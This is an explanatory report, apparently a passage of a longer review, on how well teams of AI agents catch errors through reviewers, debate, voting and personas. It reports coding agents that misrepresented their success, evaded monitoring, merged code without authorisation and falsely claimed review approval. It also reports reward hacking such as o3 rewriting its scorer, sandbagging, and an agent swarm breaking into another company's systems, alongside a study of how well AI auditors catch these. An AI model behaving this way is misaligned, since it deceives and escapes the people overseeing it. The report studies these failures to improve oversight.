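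But ignoring a reviewer sometimes prevents errors. Gemini wrongly rejected 18 of its own correct answers but left 15 of them unchanged on revision. The three it changed all became wrong. In one case, the critique used an irrelevant fact about circles to reject the correct answer of 17 as too large, and Gemini changed it to 7. If Gemini had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its final score after self-review would have been 43, nine points lower than with no review.

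Tanveer's weakest reviewer did no such damage because it rarely objected. It restated Gemini's reasoning in polished language and declared it correct, in one case endorsing an answer of 6 when the right answer was 133.

When two agents review together, a valid objection can disappear before the author sees it. Qiu and Gill tested their reviewer and critic agents on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real changes to software. When compared with human reviewers' comments, the pair's comments scored an F1 of 0.457, lower than the 0.495 of a single reviewer agent.

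In one case, the reviewer approved code that contained a bug, and the critic raised a valid concern about it. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. In another case, the critic was too agreeable, endorsing all of the reviewer's tentative worries and adding one of its own. The model judging the review marked three of the resulting five comments as fabricated.

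Checking goes wrong often enough to have its own category in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), the best-known catalogue of agent-team failures. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues summarise the catalogue as covering more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven agent frameworks and sorting 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failures of task verification. The verification group consists of ending a task too early, checking it incompletely or not at all, and checking it incorrectly. The catalogue is useful for diagnosing a team that has failed, but it contains only teams, so it can't show whether a single agent would have failed less often.

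### Separation of duties and information barriers

A developer can keep authors from ignoring critiques by giving the reviewer a veto, as Vijayaraghavan and colleagues do. They prefer vetoes to voting because a veto lets a specialised critic stop an error that all the other agents missed.

A veto also makes a reviewer's false alarms more harmful. Gemini kept its score despite its own bad reviews mainly because it ignored most of them, which it couldn't have done if the reviewer's approval had been required. Separation of duties is therefore a better idea when the reviewer rarely rejects sound work, as gpt-oss-20b did, than when the reviewer rejects a third of it.

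The software also has to enforce the separation between author and reviewer, because agents do not always respect it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some agents merged changes into the main version of a program without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. A system that records approvals itself would not have to rely on the coding agent's claims.

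Information barriers are another way to keep a reviewer independent. Waites hides the sources from the Critic because a reader who already knows them may find it hard to judge the draft independently. This is plausible, but to test it Waites would need to compare the Critic with an otherwise identical one that could read the sources.

Liu's experiment shows that withholding information from agents can also cause mistakes. Sonnet's team raised 15 false alarms, most of them from the agent that checked whether the memo stated the same income throughout. That agent objected to sentences that added a housing allowance to the income, because it hadn't been told that another agent was responsible for the sums. When Liu showed each agent the requirements that the others were checking, the false-alarm rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3% on Sonnet and from 2.5% to 1.3% on Haiku. The Qwen models showed no clear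 benefit.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe a similar problem among agents that work in parallel. If one agent assumes that the financial year ends in December and another assumes March, the agent that combines their results may be unable to detect the conflict. A barrier is safest when it hides only what could bias the reviewer and leaves each agent enough information to understand its own task.

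### False alarms at scale

Companies increasingly need to check more agent activity than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested whether models could do this checking. The study used agent logs from METR (2025), an independent evaluator that had compiled them because it lacked reliable data for testing its own AI monitors. Human reviewers had labelled where agents cheated on their tasks (reward hacking) or hid their abilities (sandbagging).

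At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. That is far better than the quarter to a third of planted errors that peer reviewers usually report, but some of the misbehaviour was easy to recognise. In one log, OpenAI's o3 had altered the function that scored its work and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now accept every submission. Most of the sandbagging was artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task and then deleted those instructions from its reasoning.

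Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an auditor reads 100,000 logs and 2% contain serious misbehaviour, about the rate Zhang found for each of two kinds. If the auditor catches 80% of the 2,000 bad logs, it will report 1,600 of them along with 4,900 sound ones, so three quarters of its reports to human investigators will be wrong. If it caught every bad log, about 71% would still be wrong.

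Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. False alarms matter less for an estimate because a researcher can measure the error rates on a labelled sample and correct for them.

AI auditors have more trouble with harder investigations. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts afterward and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that one of its analysis models often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A reviewer that reads the author's reasoning may be persuaded by it.

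*How good are slop-vestigators?* tested AI investigators on logs from another agent swarm. The best models covered at most 51% of the findings under its rubric, though they did better with more time. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues point out that judges reading one log at a time miss violations visible only across several, such as a misuse campaign spread over many sessions. Adding more judges of this kind would not help catch those violations.

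### Where the gains come from

A team of agents may outperform a single model because it does more computation, divides information differently, or uses evidence from outside the agents' own judgement. Developers often introduce all of these changes at once and credit the improvement to the separate reviewer.

Extra computation has the best support in controlled tests. On Haiku, taking the majority of three runs raised the catch rate in Liu's test from 82.5% to 84.3% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 1.3% to 0.3%. The gain is small and comes from one kind of document. Extra calls don't always help, since neither self-review nor adding one or two separate reviewers improved Sonnet's score on Qiu and Gill's programming problems.

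The evidence about dividing information among agents is mixed. AutoMETA may have benefited from giving each agent just one study to read, but its experiment did not separate the effect of this from the effects of critique and revision. Liu's agents made fewer mistakes with more information on two models, but not on the others.

Outside evidence includes source documents, program test results, and the output of a proof checker, which is software that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows formal rules. The argument for using such evidence is strong because a confident reply can persuade a critic to drop a valid objection but can't change a test result. Huang and colleagues (2024), whom both Tanveer and Qiu and Gill cite, also found that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without external feedback. However, tests cover only the cases that someone thought to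 include, and a proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user needed.

Qiu and Gill partially test this idea. After seeing the false consensus, they changed the instructions so that the critic had to say whether it could cite code that contradicted the review. If it could not, the reviewer had to cite code to keep or drop the disputed comment. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the best score of any method they compared on that benchmark. But they revised the instructions after studying failures on the same 100 software changes, so the new instructions may be partly tailored to those examples. The agents could also already see the code, so the change improved their use of existing evidence rather than adding new evidence.

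Haiku caught 75.2% of the arithmetic errors in Liu's memos as a single agent and the same share as a team of three. Liu had confirmed the labels for these errors with an ordinary program that recalculated them from the finished memos, and it matched the labels in every case. A program would not do as well on real memos, which vary more than synthetic ones, but it would still check sums better than a third agent. A single agent can also run such a program, or look up a source, before it hands in its work.

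## Does discussion among agents correct errors or spread them?

Discussion both corrects and spreads errors, and in most controlled tests the two effects nearly cancel out. Agents that discuss a question usually do better than one agent answering once, but seldom much better than they would by answering separately and voting, which uses less computation. Discussion may still have an advantage in catching errors, because unlike a vote, it can sometimes correct a team in which most agents start out wrong.

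In most of the teams described so far, one agent does the work and another reviews it. In multi-agent debate, every agent answers the same question and then reviews the other agents' answers.

### How a debate works

The usual procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone and explains its reasoning. The software then shows each agent the others' answers and asks for an updated one. This step can be repeated for several rounds, and then the most common answer usually becomes the team's. The agents are often copies of one base model, and they start with different answers because a model picks its words partly at random.

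In one example, agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent went wrong in its algebra and answered 225 after trial and error. The second worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, making 595 gems. After reading this, the first agent accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It needed another round to reach 595, while the second agent kept the right answer throughout.

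Debate can also spread errors. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of debate methods, describes a case in which an agent began with correct reasoning but abandoned it after reading its peers' wrong answers. The group then settled on a wrong answer. The agent that counted the gems correctly had only one opponent, and it might also have given in if two others had answered 225.

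### Debate against a vote

Du and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate for two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic was 82%, compared with 67% for a single agent. Debate also improved factual accuracy, from 66% to 74% on short biographies of computer scientists and from 64% to 71% on exam questions.

A majority vote among three agents answering independently got only 69% of the arithmetic right, so debate seemed to improve accuracy more than voting did. The gap was much smaller on school mathematics problems, where debate scored 85% and voting 81%, a difference within the margin of error. The debates also took at least twice as many calls to the model as the votes, and Du and colleagues did not report a majority vote for the factual tests.

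Later comparisons have been less favourable to debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several debate designs with a simple vote, using five agents and seven tests. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate design 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote needed only the five initial answers, while the debates added at least two more rounds.

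Those averages slightly overstate how well voting did. With Qwen, voting scored 99% on a simple arithmetic test, compared with 76% for the best debate design, but both averaged about 73% on the other six tests. With Llama, voting still led by about two points on those six tests.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on 23 small open models, using more closely matched compute. In the debate, three agents produced nine answers over three rounds. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy.

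| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on common sense was statistically significant. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because agents reread each other's answers every round. Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

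Ferreira and colleagues also repeated an early test in which debate had improved factual accuracy. The task was to write biographies of computer scientists. Of the claims that judges could check, 54.6% were correct when an agent wrote alone and 55.6% after a debate.

Debate did slightly better in M3MAD-Bench. On seven text-only tests, Du and colleagues' debate procedure beat a vote among five answers for four of five models, but never by more than 1.3 points, and it used slightly more answers. On questions with a definite answer, debate therefore looks about as accurate as voting. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models, and the strongest current models might behave differently.

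### Why debate might change nothing on average

Voting works when agents make different mistakes. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of each other, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance on a question with two possible answers, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. Discussion can beat a vote only if agents with the right answer persuade others more often than they are persuaded to give it up.

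Choi and colleagues argue mathematically that discussion alone doesn't correct errors. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Each time the agent reads an answer from another agent, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Suppose every agent puts a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so that each has a 60% chance of being right. An agent then reads five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average three of the five are right, so its weights become 6 and 4 and its chance of being right is still 60%. If four are right, its chance rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. These gains and losses cancel out on average, however many rounds the agents go through. This makes an agent's chance of being right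 a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

The proof assumes that agents update by counting answers, so a sound argument for the right answer is no more persuasive than a bad argument for the wrong one. It also assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the average agent whose answers it reads. That is reasonable for copies of one model, but not for a weak model reading the answers of stronger ones.

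In the treasure-chest debate, the first agent redid the subtraction and saw that 140 was correct, rather than counting answers. If agents often check each other's reasoning like this, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones, and debate should improve accuracy.

There is some evidence that discussion corrects errors. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one (7.6% against 4.0% of cases). In a smaller set of their experiments, teams built from a single model overturned 43% of the wrong majorities they started with. So the martingale is only an approximation, although Choi and colleagues found that individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

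Discussion can also make the final vote less useful, even if it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. A vote removes mistakes that only a few agents make, but agents tend to make the same mistakes after a discussion. This may have happened to Qwen on arithmetic. Single agents got 81% right and a vote among five independent answers got 99%, but a vote after two rounds of discussion got only 76%.

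If agents abandon right answers as often as they adopt them, protecting the right ones could help a team. Choi and colleagues first tried this with a rule that froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 71% to 83%. A real team doesn't know which answers are correct, so the researchers also tried freezing an agent's answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. That raised the average to 75%, slightly below the 77% from a vote without discussion.

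### When agents abandon correct answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found more harm from debate than Ferreira and colleagues did. They formed ten three-agent teams from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each team's majority answer before and after two rounds of debate on three tests. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The worst result was a drop from 40% to 28% on exam questions, in a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents. On the same questions, a team with one agent of each kind improved from 58% to 63%.

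Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. Telling agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer did not significantly reduce these changes.

An outnumbered agent can have good reason to adopt the majority's answer. Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. When one disagrees with the other two, it is right only 30% of the time, so switching makes it more accurate on average. But switching doesn't change the team's majority vote, and it removes the only sign that the majority might be wrong. A team that is supposed to catch errors needs to investigate the disagreement, because the majority is wrong in 30% of such cases.

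Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the main problem was what they call collective delusion, in which agents reinforce each other's incorrect assumptions. In another 17, the correct answer came up during the debate but was not chosen as the final answer. In the remaining 18, the main problem was either that a correct agent conformed to a wrong consensus or that the debate degenerated into repetition or broken formatting.

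These figures suggest that agents sharing a mistake is a bigger problem than agents abandoning the truth. But all 100 debates failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often debate does harm, and a vote might have failed on many of the same questions. Pitre and colleagues examined a much larger collection of failed discussions, which has the same limitation. They found that agents had settled on an answer too early in 1,913 discussions, and in 1,053 of these had treated agreement itself as evidence.

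Some of the apparent harm from debate may come from models running out of room to answer. A debate's transcript grows every round, and Ferreira and colleagues found that it sometimes filled the context window. The model then gave a blank answer, which the scoring software counted as wrong. One model scored 24% on a set of science questions with a small window and 82% with a larger one. In one set of comparisons, debate at first seemed 1.8 points worse than voting, but almost the whole gap disappeared after the researchers fixed this problem.

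### Teams with an expert

A vote gives every agent equal weight, which is a drawback if one knows much more than the others. Discussion should help, because the expert can explain why the others are mistaken. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four agents that talked freely for four rounds.

Some of their tasks came from research on human teams. In Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and its error is the distance between its ranking and the US Coast Guard's. One agent received the Coast Guard's reasoning, but the teams' error was still 56% higher than that agent's error when it worked alone. Teams that knew which agent was the expert did no better, with an error 59% higher than the expert's alone. Knowing this helped somewhat on a task about choosing a student president, where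 the teams' excess error fell from 99% to 74%.

The transcripts suggest the teams compromised too much. In a similar task about surviving on the moon, the expert argued against moving a portable heating unit up the list, because the crew would be on the light side of the moon and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent said the expert had raised valid points, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

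Pappu and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on people, in which teams matched their best member once they knew who that was. Teams that didn't know usually beat their average member but not their best. Pappu and colleagues did not test human teams themselves. The agents in these tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were old models by 2026.

They also tested stronger models on standard benchmarks, with different results. The last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary team that always picked the right answer if any member had it.

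| Benchmark | Team | Team that knew the expert | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, ordinary teams, which did not know who their expert was, scored 28.0%, compared with 47.5% for the imaginary team, a relative gap of 41.1%. For teams that knew the expert, the gap was about 24%. The paper's abstract wrongly reports the 41.1% as a loss relative to the expert's performance among teams that knew who the expert was. Ordinary teams scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, and teams that knew the expert beat that model on four.

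That knowledge would be hard to get in practice, because the researchers identified an expert for each question by checking which models had answered it correctly. On the benchmarks, the teams could use good information about expertise when they had it. For most users, the more relevant result is that ordinary team discussion did slightly worse than the best model alone, and much worse on MATH-500.

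Compromise does limit the damage a bad agent can do. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's final ranking was barely worse. But a lone reviewer who has found a real error is outnumbered just as the saboteur was, so a team that averages out sabotage will often average out the reviewer's correction too.

### Private judgement and recorded dissent

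Human committees conform as well. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed that people will go along with a majority's plainly wrong judgement. Later researchers found that seeing other people's estimates can make a group's estimates more alike without making them more accurate. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member has, though open disagreement can help correct this.

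Agents may conform more than people do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and created a matching agent for each participant, starting from that person's initial answer. The agent groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups did. When the agents used a reasoning mode, they agreed nearly unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. The rate of full agreement among the human groups is uncertain. It ranges from 24% to 57% depending on how Shao scored it, partly because about a fifth of the people never posted anything.

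Institutions try to limit conformity by collecting judgements before discussion and recording dissent. For example, grant panels often ask members to submit scores before they meet, which resembles an independent double-check in a hospital. Many courts publish dissenting opinions.

In standard multi-agent debate, every agent already answers alone in the first round. Pappu and colleagues also collected individual opinions before discussion, and their teams still compromised. An agent can write down a private answer and then drop it during discussion, so any protection depends on how the team uses that answer. A majority vote provides some protection because it counts the answers before anyone can change them.

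Researchers have begun to test the other half of the rule, that members should voice their dissent. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave each agent different clues, so that a team could find the right answer only by sharing them. In every round they recorded what an agent told the team, and separately asked it the same question with an assurance that nobody would see the reply. An agent withheld dissent if it had privately disagreed with the majority but publicly stated the majority's answer. (They do not assume that the private reply shows what a model really believes.)

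Their mathematical model predicts when a correct minority will grow. Let c be the share of disagreements that agents withhold, and a the share of those withheld disagreements in which the agent comes to hold the majority's answer privately as well. Let γ be the net rate at which agents who see dissent correct themselves. The minority grows if voiced dissent corrects agents faster than withheld dissent converts them:

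(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, for example, a correct minority can win as long as agents withhold less than 40% of their disagreements. If a rises to 0.6, the limit falls to 25%.

Telling agents to answer honestly made them withhold dissent less and increased the gain from discussion, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. Mansuri and colleagues also forced agents in four models to withhold all dissent, which nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing agents to voice all dissent helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private.

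An instruction to speak up therefore helps only if an agent still disagrees. Models that reasoned before answering withheld less dissent than the others, but when they went along with the majority, they more often adopted its answer in private too. They also tended to share the clues that supported their own choice. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion, but it may still be a bad idea for a team in general, because the same model may then be worse at finding errors in the first place.

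Ordering an agent to disagree doesn't seem to work either. M3MAD-Bench tests a debate method in which one agent must play devil's advocate. On the text-only tests, all five models did worse with this method than with a single agent answering directly, and the weakest model's average accuracy fell from 51% to 38%. An agent told to object will object to right answers as well as wrong ones, so the team learns very little from its dissent.

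None of these experiments tests recorded dissent as courts use it, where readers get the minority's reasons along with the decision. A developer could do this easily by saving each agent's first answer and showing the user any that differ from the team's conclusion. This might help with failures like the 17 debates in which the right answer came up and then got lost, though users would also have to read many wrong dissents.

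## Do role descriptions give agents different expertise?

Role descriptions mostly change what an agent looks for, how it writes and how readily it objects. They can't add knowledge that the base model lacks, and in most tests they have left accuracy about the same or lowered it slightly. Developers who want agents with different expertise should probably give them different documents or tools.

### What a persona can change

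Suppose a company drafts a report with two doubtful claims. The first is that a training course raised sales by 12%, based on comparing shops that volunteered for it with shops that didn't. The second is that the company can deduct the whole cost of the course from this year's taxable profits. A developer gives the report to two agents with the same base model, telling one that it is a statistician and the other that it is a tax lawyer. The statistician will probably object that better-run shops may have been more likely to volunteer, and the tax lawyer will probably question the deduction.

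Either agent could have written both of these reviews, even though they look like the work of two experts. The model's knowledge of volunteers and deductions is the same under either label, so a single agent told to check the statistics and the tax treatment could raise both objections. The labels only changed which issues each agent focused on. That can be useful, but a developer can get the same effect with a checklist, as Liu did.

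If the government changes the rule on deductions after the model's training ends, an agent playing a tax lawyer will apply the old rule, perhaps in convincing legal prose. An agent with no persona but a copy of the new rule could catch the mistake.

A persona can also change how likely an error must seem before the model reports it. Suppose a model puts the chance of an error at 40% for one claim and 35% for another, and only the first is wrong. A lenient reviewer that reports claims above 50% will miss the error, while a ruthless one that reports claims above 30% will catch it but also flag the correct claim. The ruthless reviewer catches more errors, but it is no better at telling the two claims apart.

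Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that describing a model as a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests it refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. More refusals alone don't show that the model got better at recognising harmful requests.

### Expert labels and accuracy

Hu and colleagues found that expert personas lowered accuracy on factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a model correctly calculated the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, but when given a mathematician's persona, it gave nine as the number of outcomes below 3, when there is only one. Personas did improve scores on tasks that depend more on format and tone, such as extracting information from a text.

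Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, got more favourable results from nine open models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and kind of expert, personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best. With a persona whose speciality matched each question, it improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. The persona may have prompted the model to use knowledge it would not otherwise have applied.

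Other personas in the same study hurt performance. Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks when the persona had a very narrow speciality, and better on half as many. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Developers who give their reviewing agents colourful biographies may therefore be making the agents worse.

Personas are better at making a model sound like an expert than at making it more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers without being told which ones used a role. Roles chosen to suit each question raised the average score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5, but lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55.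 The accuracy score hardly changed (4.05 without a role, 4.01 with one).

The roles helped somewhat with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, where cautious, structured answers are valuable. In a review, though, sounding more expert without being more accurate is a drawback, because the author or user may give the objections too much weight.

### Personas in teams

In *MARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly tested personas on reviewing agents. Their system of reviewers and a deciding agent is the one Qiu and Gill compared with their own. In one version, the reviewers had contrasting characters, such as conservative and aggressive. The table gives the accuracy of the team's final answers, first without personas and then with them.

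| Model | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3% / 34.0% | 71.0% / 72.0% | 75.7% / 73.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% / 47.0% | 85.7% / 85.7% | 98.0% / 97.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 37.3% / 35.7% | 63.0% / 66.7% | 69.0% / 66.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22b | 44.0% / 40.0% | 77.7% / 80.0% | 90.3% / 88.7% |
| Llama3.3-70b | 60.0% / 56.7% | 84.7% / 82.7% | 97.7% / 97.0% |

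Personas lowered accuracy for all five models on both science and mathematics. Each score comes from only three runs of 100 questions, so any one of these ten drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them. On the exam questions, three models improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

After reading the reviews, Wang and colleagues suggested two explanations. The first is that reviewers running on one model already vary somewhat by chance, and the personas added little to that variation. The second is that aggressive reviewers criticised correct answers, which confused the deciding agent and led it to over-correct. Such over-correction is to be expected when reviewers have a lower threshold for objecting.

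Final accuracy only indirectly measures what the reviewers caught. The blogger clementzach measured catch rates directly in a small test on code, but judged the effect of personas too small to measure.

Ferreira and colleagues tested personas in debates among small models. The personas they wrote described reasoning styles, some of them extreme, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Across four tests, debates averaged 84.4% without personas and 81.9% when the agents had very different personas. A vote among nine independent answers from the same model, without personas or discussion, scored 84.8%.

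Perhaps such different characters simply couldn't work together. To check, the researchers also built teams whose personas were nearly identical. They measured how different a team's personas were by feeding each description to the model and comparing the resulting internal representations. For two personas with similarity s, the diversity score is the determinant of a small table of similarities:

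D = 1 − s²

Two personas with a similarity of 0.9 get a score of 0.19, and two with a similarity of 0.2 get 0.96. The calculation is longer for three personas, but the score is still close to 0 when two of them are almost the same.

Nearly identical personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on exam questions and 7.3 on common sense compared with debates without personas. More diverse teams recovered some of the loss, including 2.9 points on exam questions. Ferreira and colleagues therefore blame a "persona tax", a loss of accuracy from adopting any persona at all. The length of the descriptions explained less than 9% of the variation in how much different personas lowered accuracy.

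Agents in diverse teams did not disagree more in the first round than agents in uniform teams. This is the most relevant result for error-catching because a second reviewer is useful mainly when it notices something the first one missed. In these debates, the more varied personas don't seem to have produced more varied answers.

These were styles of reasoning, though, not areas of expertise. The tax was also smaller for stronger models. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest of the 23 models, persona teams instead beat the matched vote, 87% to 83% on exam questions and 91% to 89% on common sense. Each test had 100 questions, so these leads of four and two questions could easily be luck. They are still a reason not to assume that the tax applies to the strongest current models, which are far more capable than any in the study.

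### When different personas behave alike

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call persona collapse, in which agents with very different descriptions behave similarly. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation and political views. They had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

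Each set of 44 answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and three measures describe how the points are spread:

- *Coverage* is the share of the human range that the personas reach. The researchers draw a sphere around each person, just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona.
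- *Uniformity* shows whether the personas are bunched together. It compares the distance from random locations to the nearest persona (u) with the distance from personas to their own nearest neighbours (w), using H = Σu / (Σu + Σw). Randomly scattered points give about 0.5. If random locations are on average three times as far from a persona as personas are from each other, H is 0.75.
- *Complexity* estimates in how many independent ways the answers vary. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a line, and four times as many if they lie on a flat surface. Faster growth means more dimensions.

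| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Most of the models produced clusters of similar characters that varied in fewer ways than people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, had plenty of variety, but almost none of it fell within the human range. Adding more personas didn't solve the problem. On a separate set of 131 moral scenarios, a persona's political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers.

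The models did respond to traits that the descriptions stated explicitly, and usually exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. Psychologists consider a difference of two standard deviations huge. By analogy, an agent told to be sceptical may be conspicuously sceptical but otherwise read a document the same way its teammates do.

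That is only an analogy, because a personality test doesn't measure which errors a reviewer notices. A good review team also doesn't need to resemble the American population. The collapse varied by task too. CoSER-Llama-8B's answers were among the most alike on the personality test but the most varied on the moral scenarios. The study included no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

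### Personas and coordination

The best evidence that personas help a group comes from Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all behave identically can get stuck in this game. If the target is 63 and everyone guesses 6, the total is 60. If everyone then guesses 7, the total is 70. The group can reach 63 only if some agents guess differently.

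Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Agents with detailed personas settled into more stable individual habits than agents without them, with some regularly guessing higher than others. When Riedl also told them to think about what the other agents might do, their guesses began to complement each other. Win rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, but in tests with three other capable models, groups with personas won more often than groups without.

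So personas can give agents stable differences, which could help a review team divide its work. A team might cover more of a long document if one agent tended to start with the tables and another with the text, although a developer could assign those parts directly. The guessing game requires no specialised knowledge, so it can't show whether personas provide any.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, gave agents personas that differed in age, gender, ethnicity and type of occupation. On average, the personas lowered accuracy by 1.35 percentage points in teams of equals and by 0.3 points in teams with a leader. Team structure mattered more, since teams of equals did about five points better than teams with a leader.

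The effects of personas varied by task. In teams of three equals, they appeared to help with detecting implicit hate speech. On common-sense questions, Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of equals did worse with personas than without, but somewhat better when the personas were more varied. The individual results need caution because the paper wrongly marks even a t-statistic of 0.25 as significant. The models were also small, and demographic traits are a poor substitute for professional knowledge.

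### Assigned and sincere dissent

Human groups also assign roles in the hope of getting better criticism, for example by asking someone to play devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared role-played dissent with having a member who really disagreed. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known not to believe it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three devil's advocates.

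Nemeth and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which a devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their original view. One explanation, from the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

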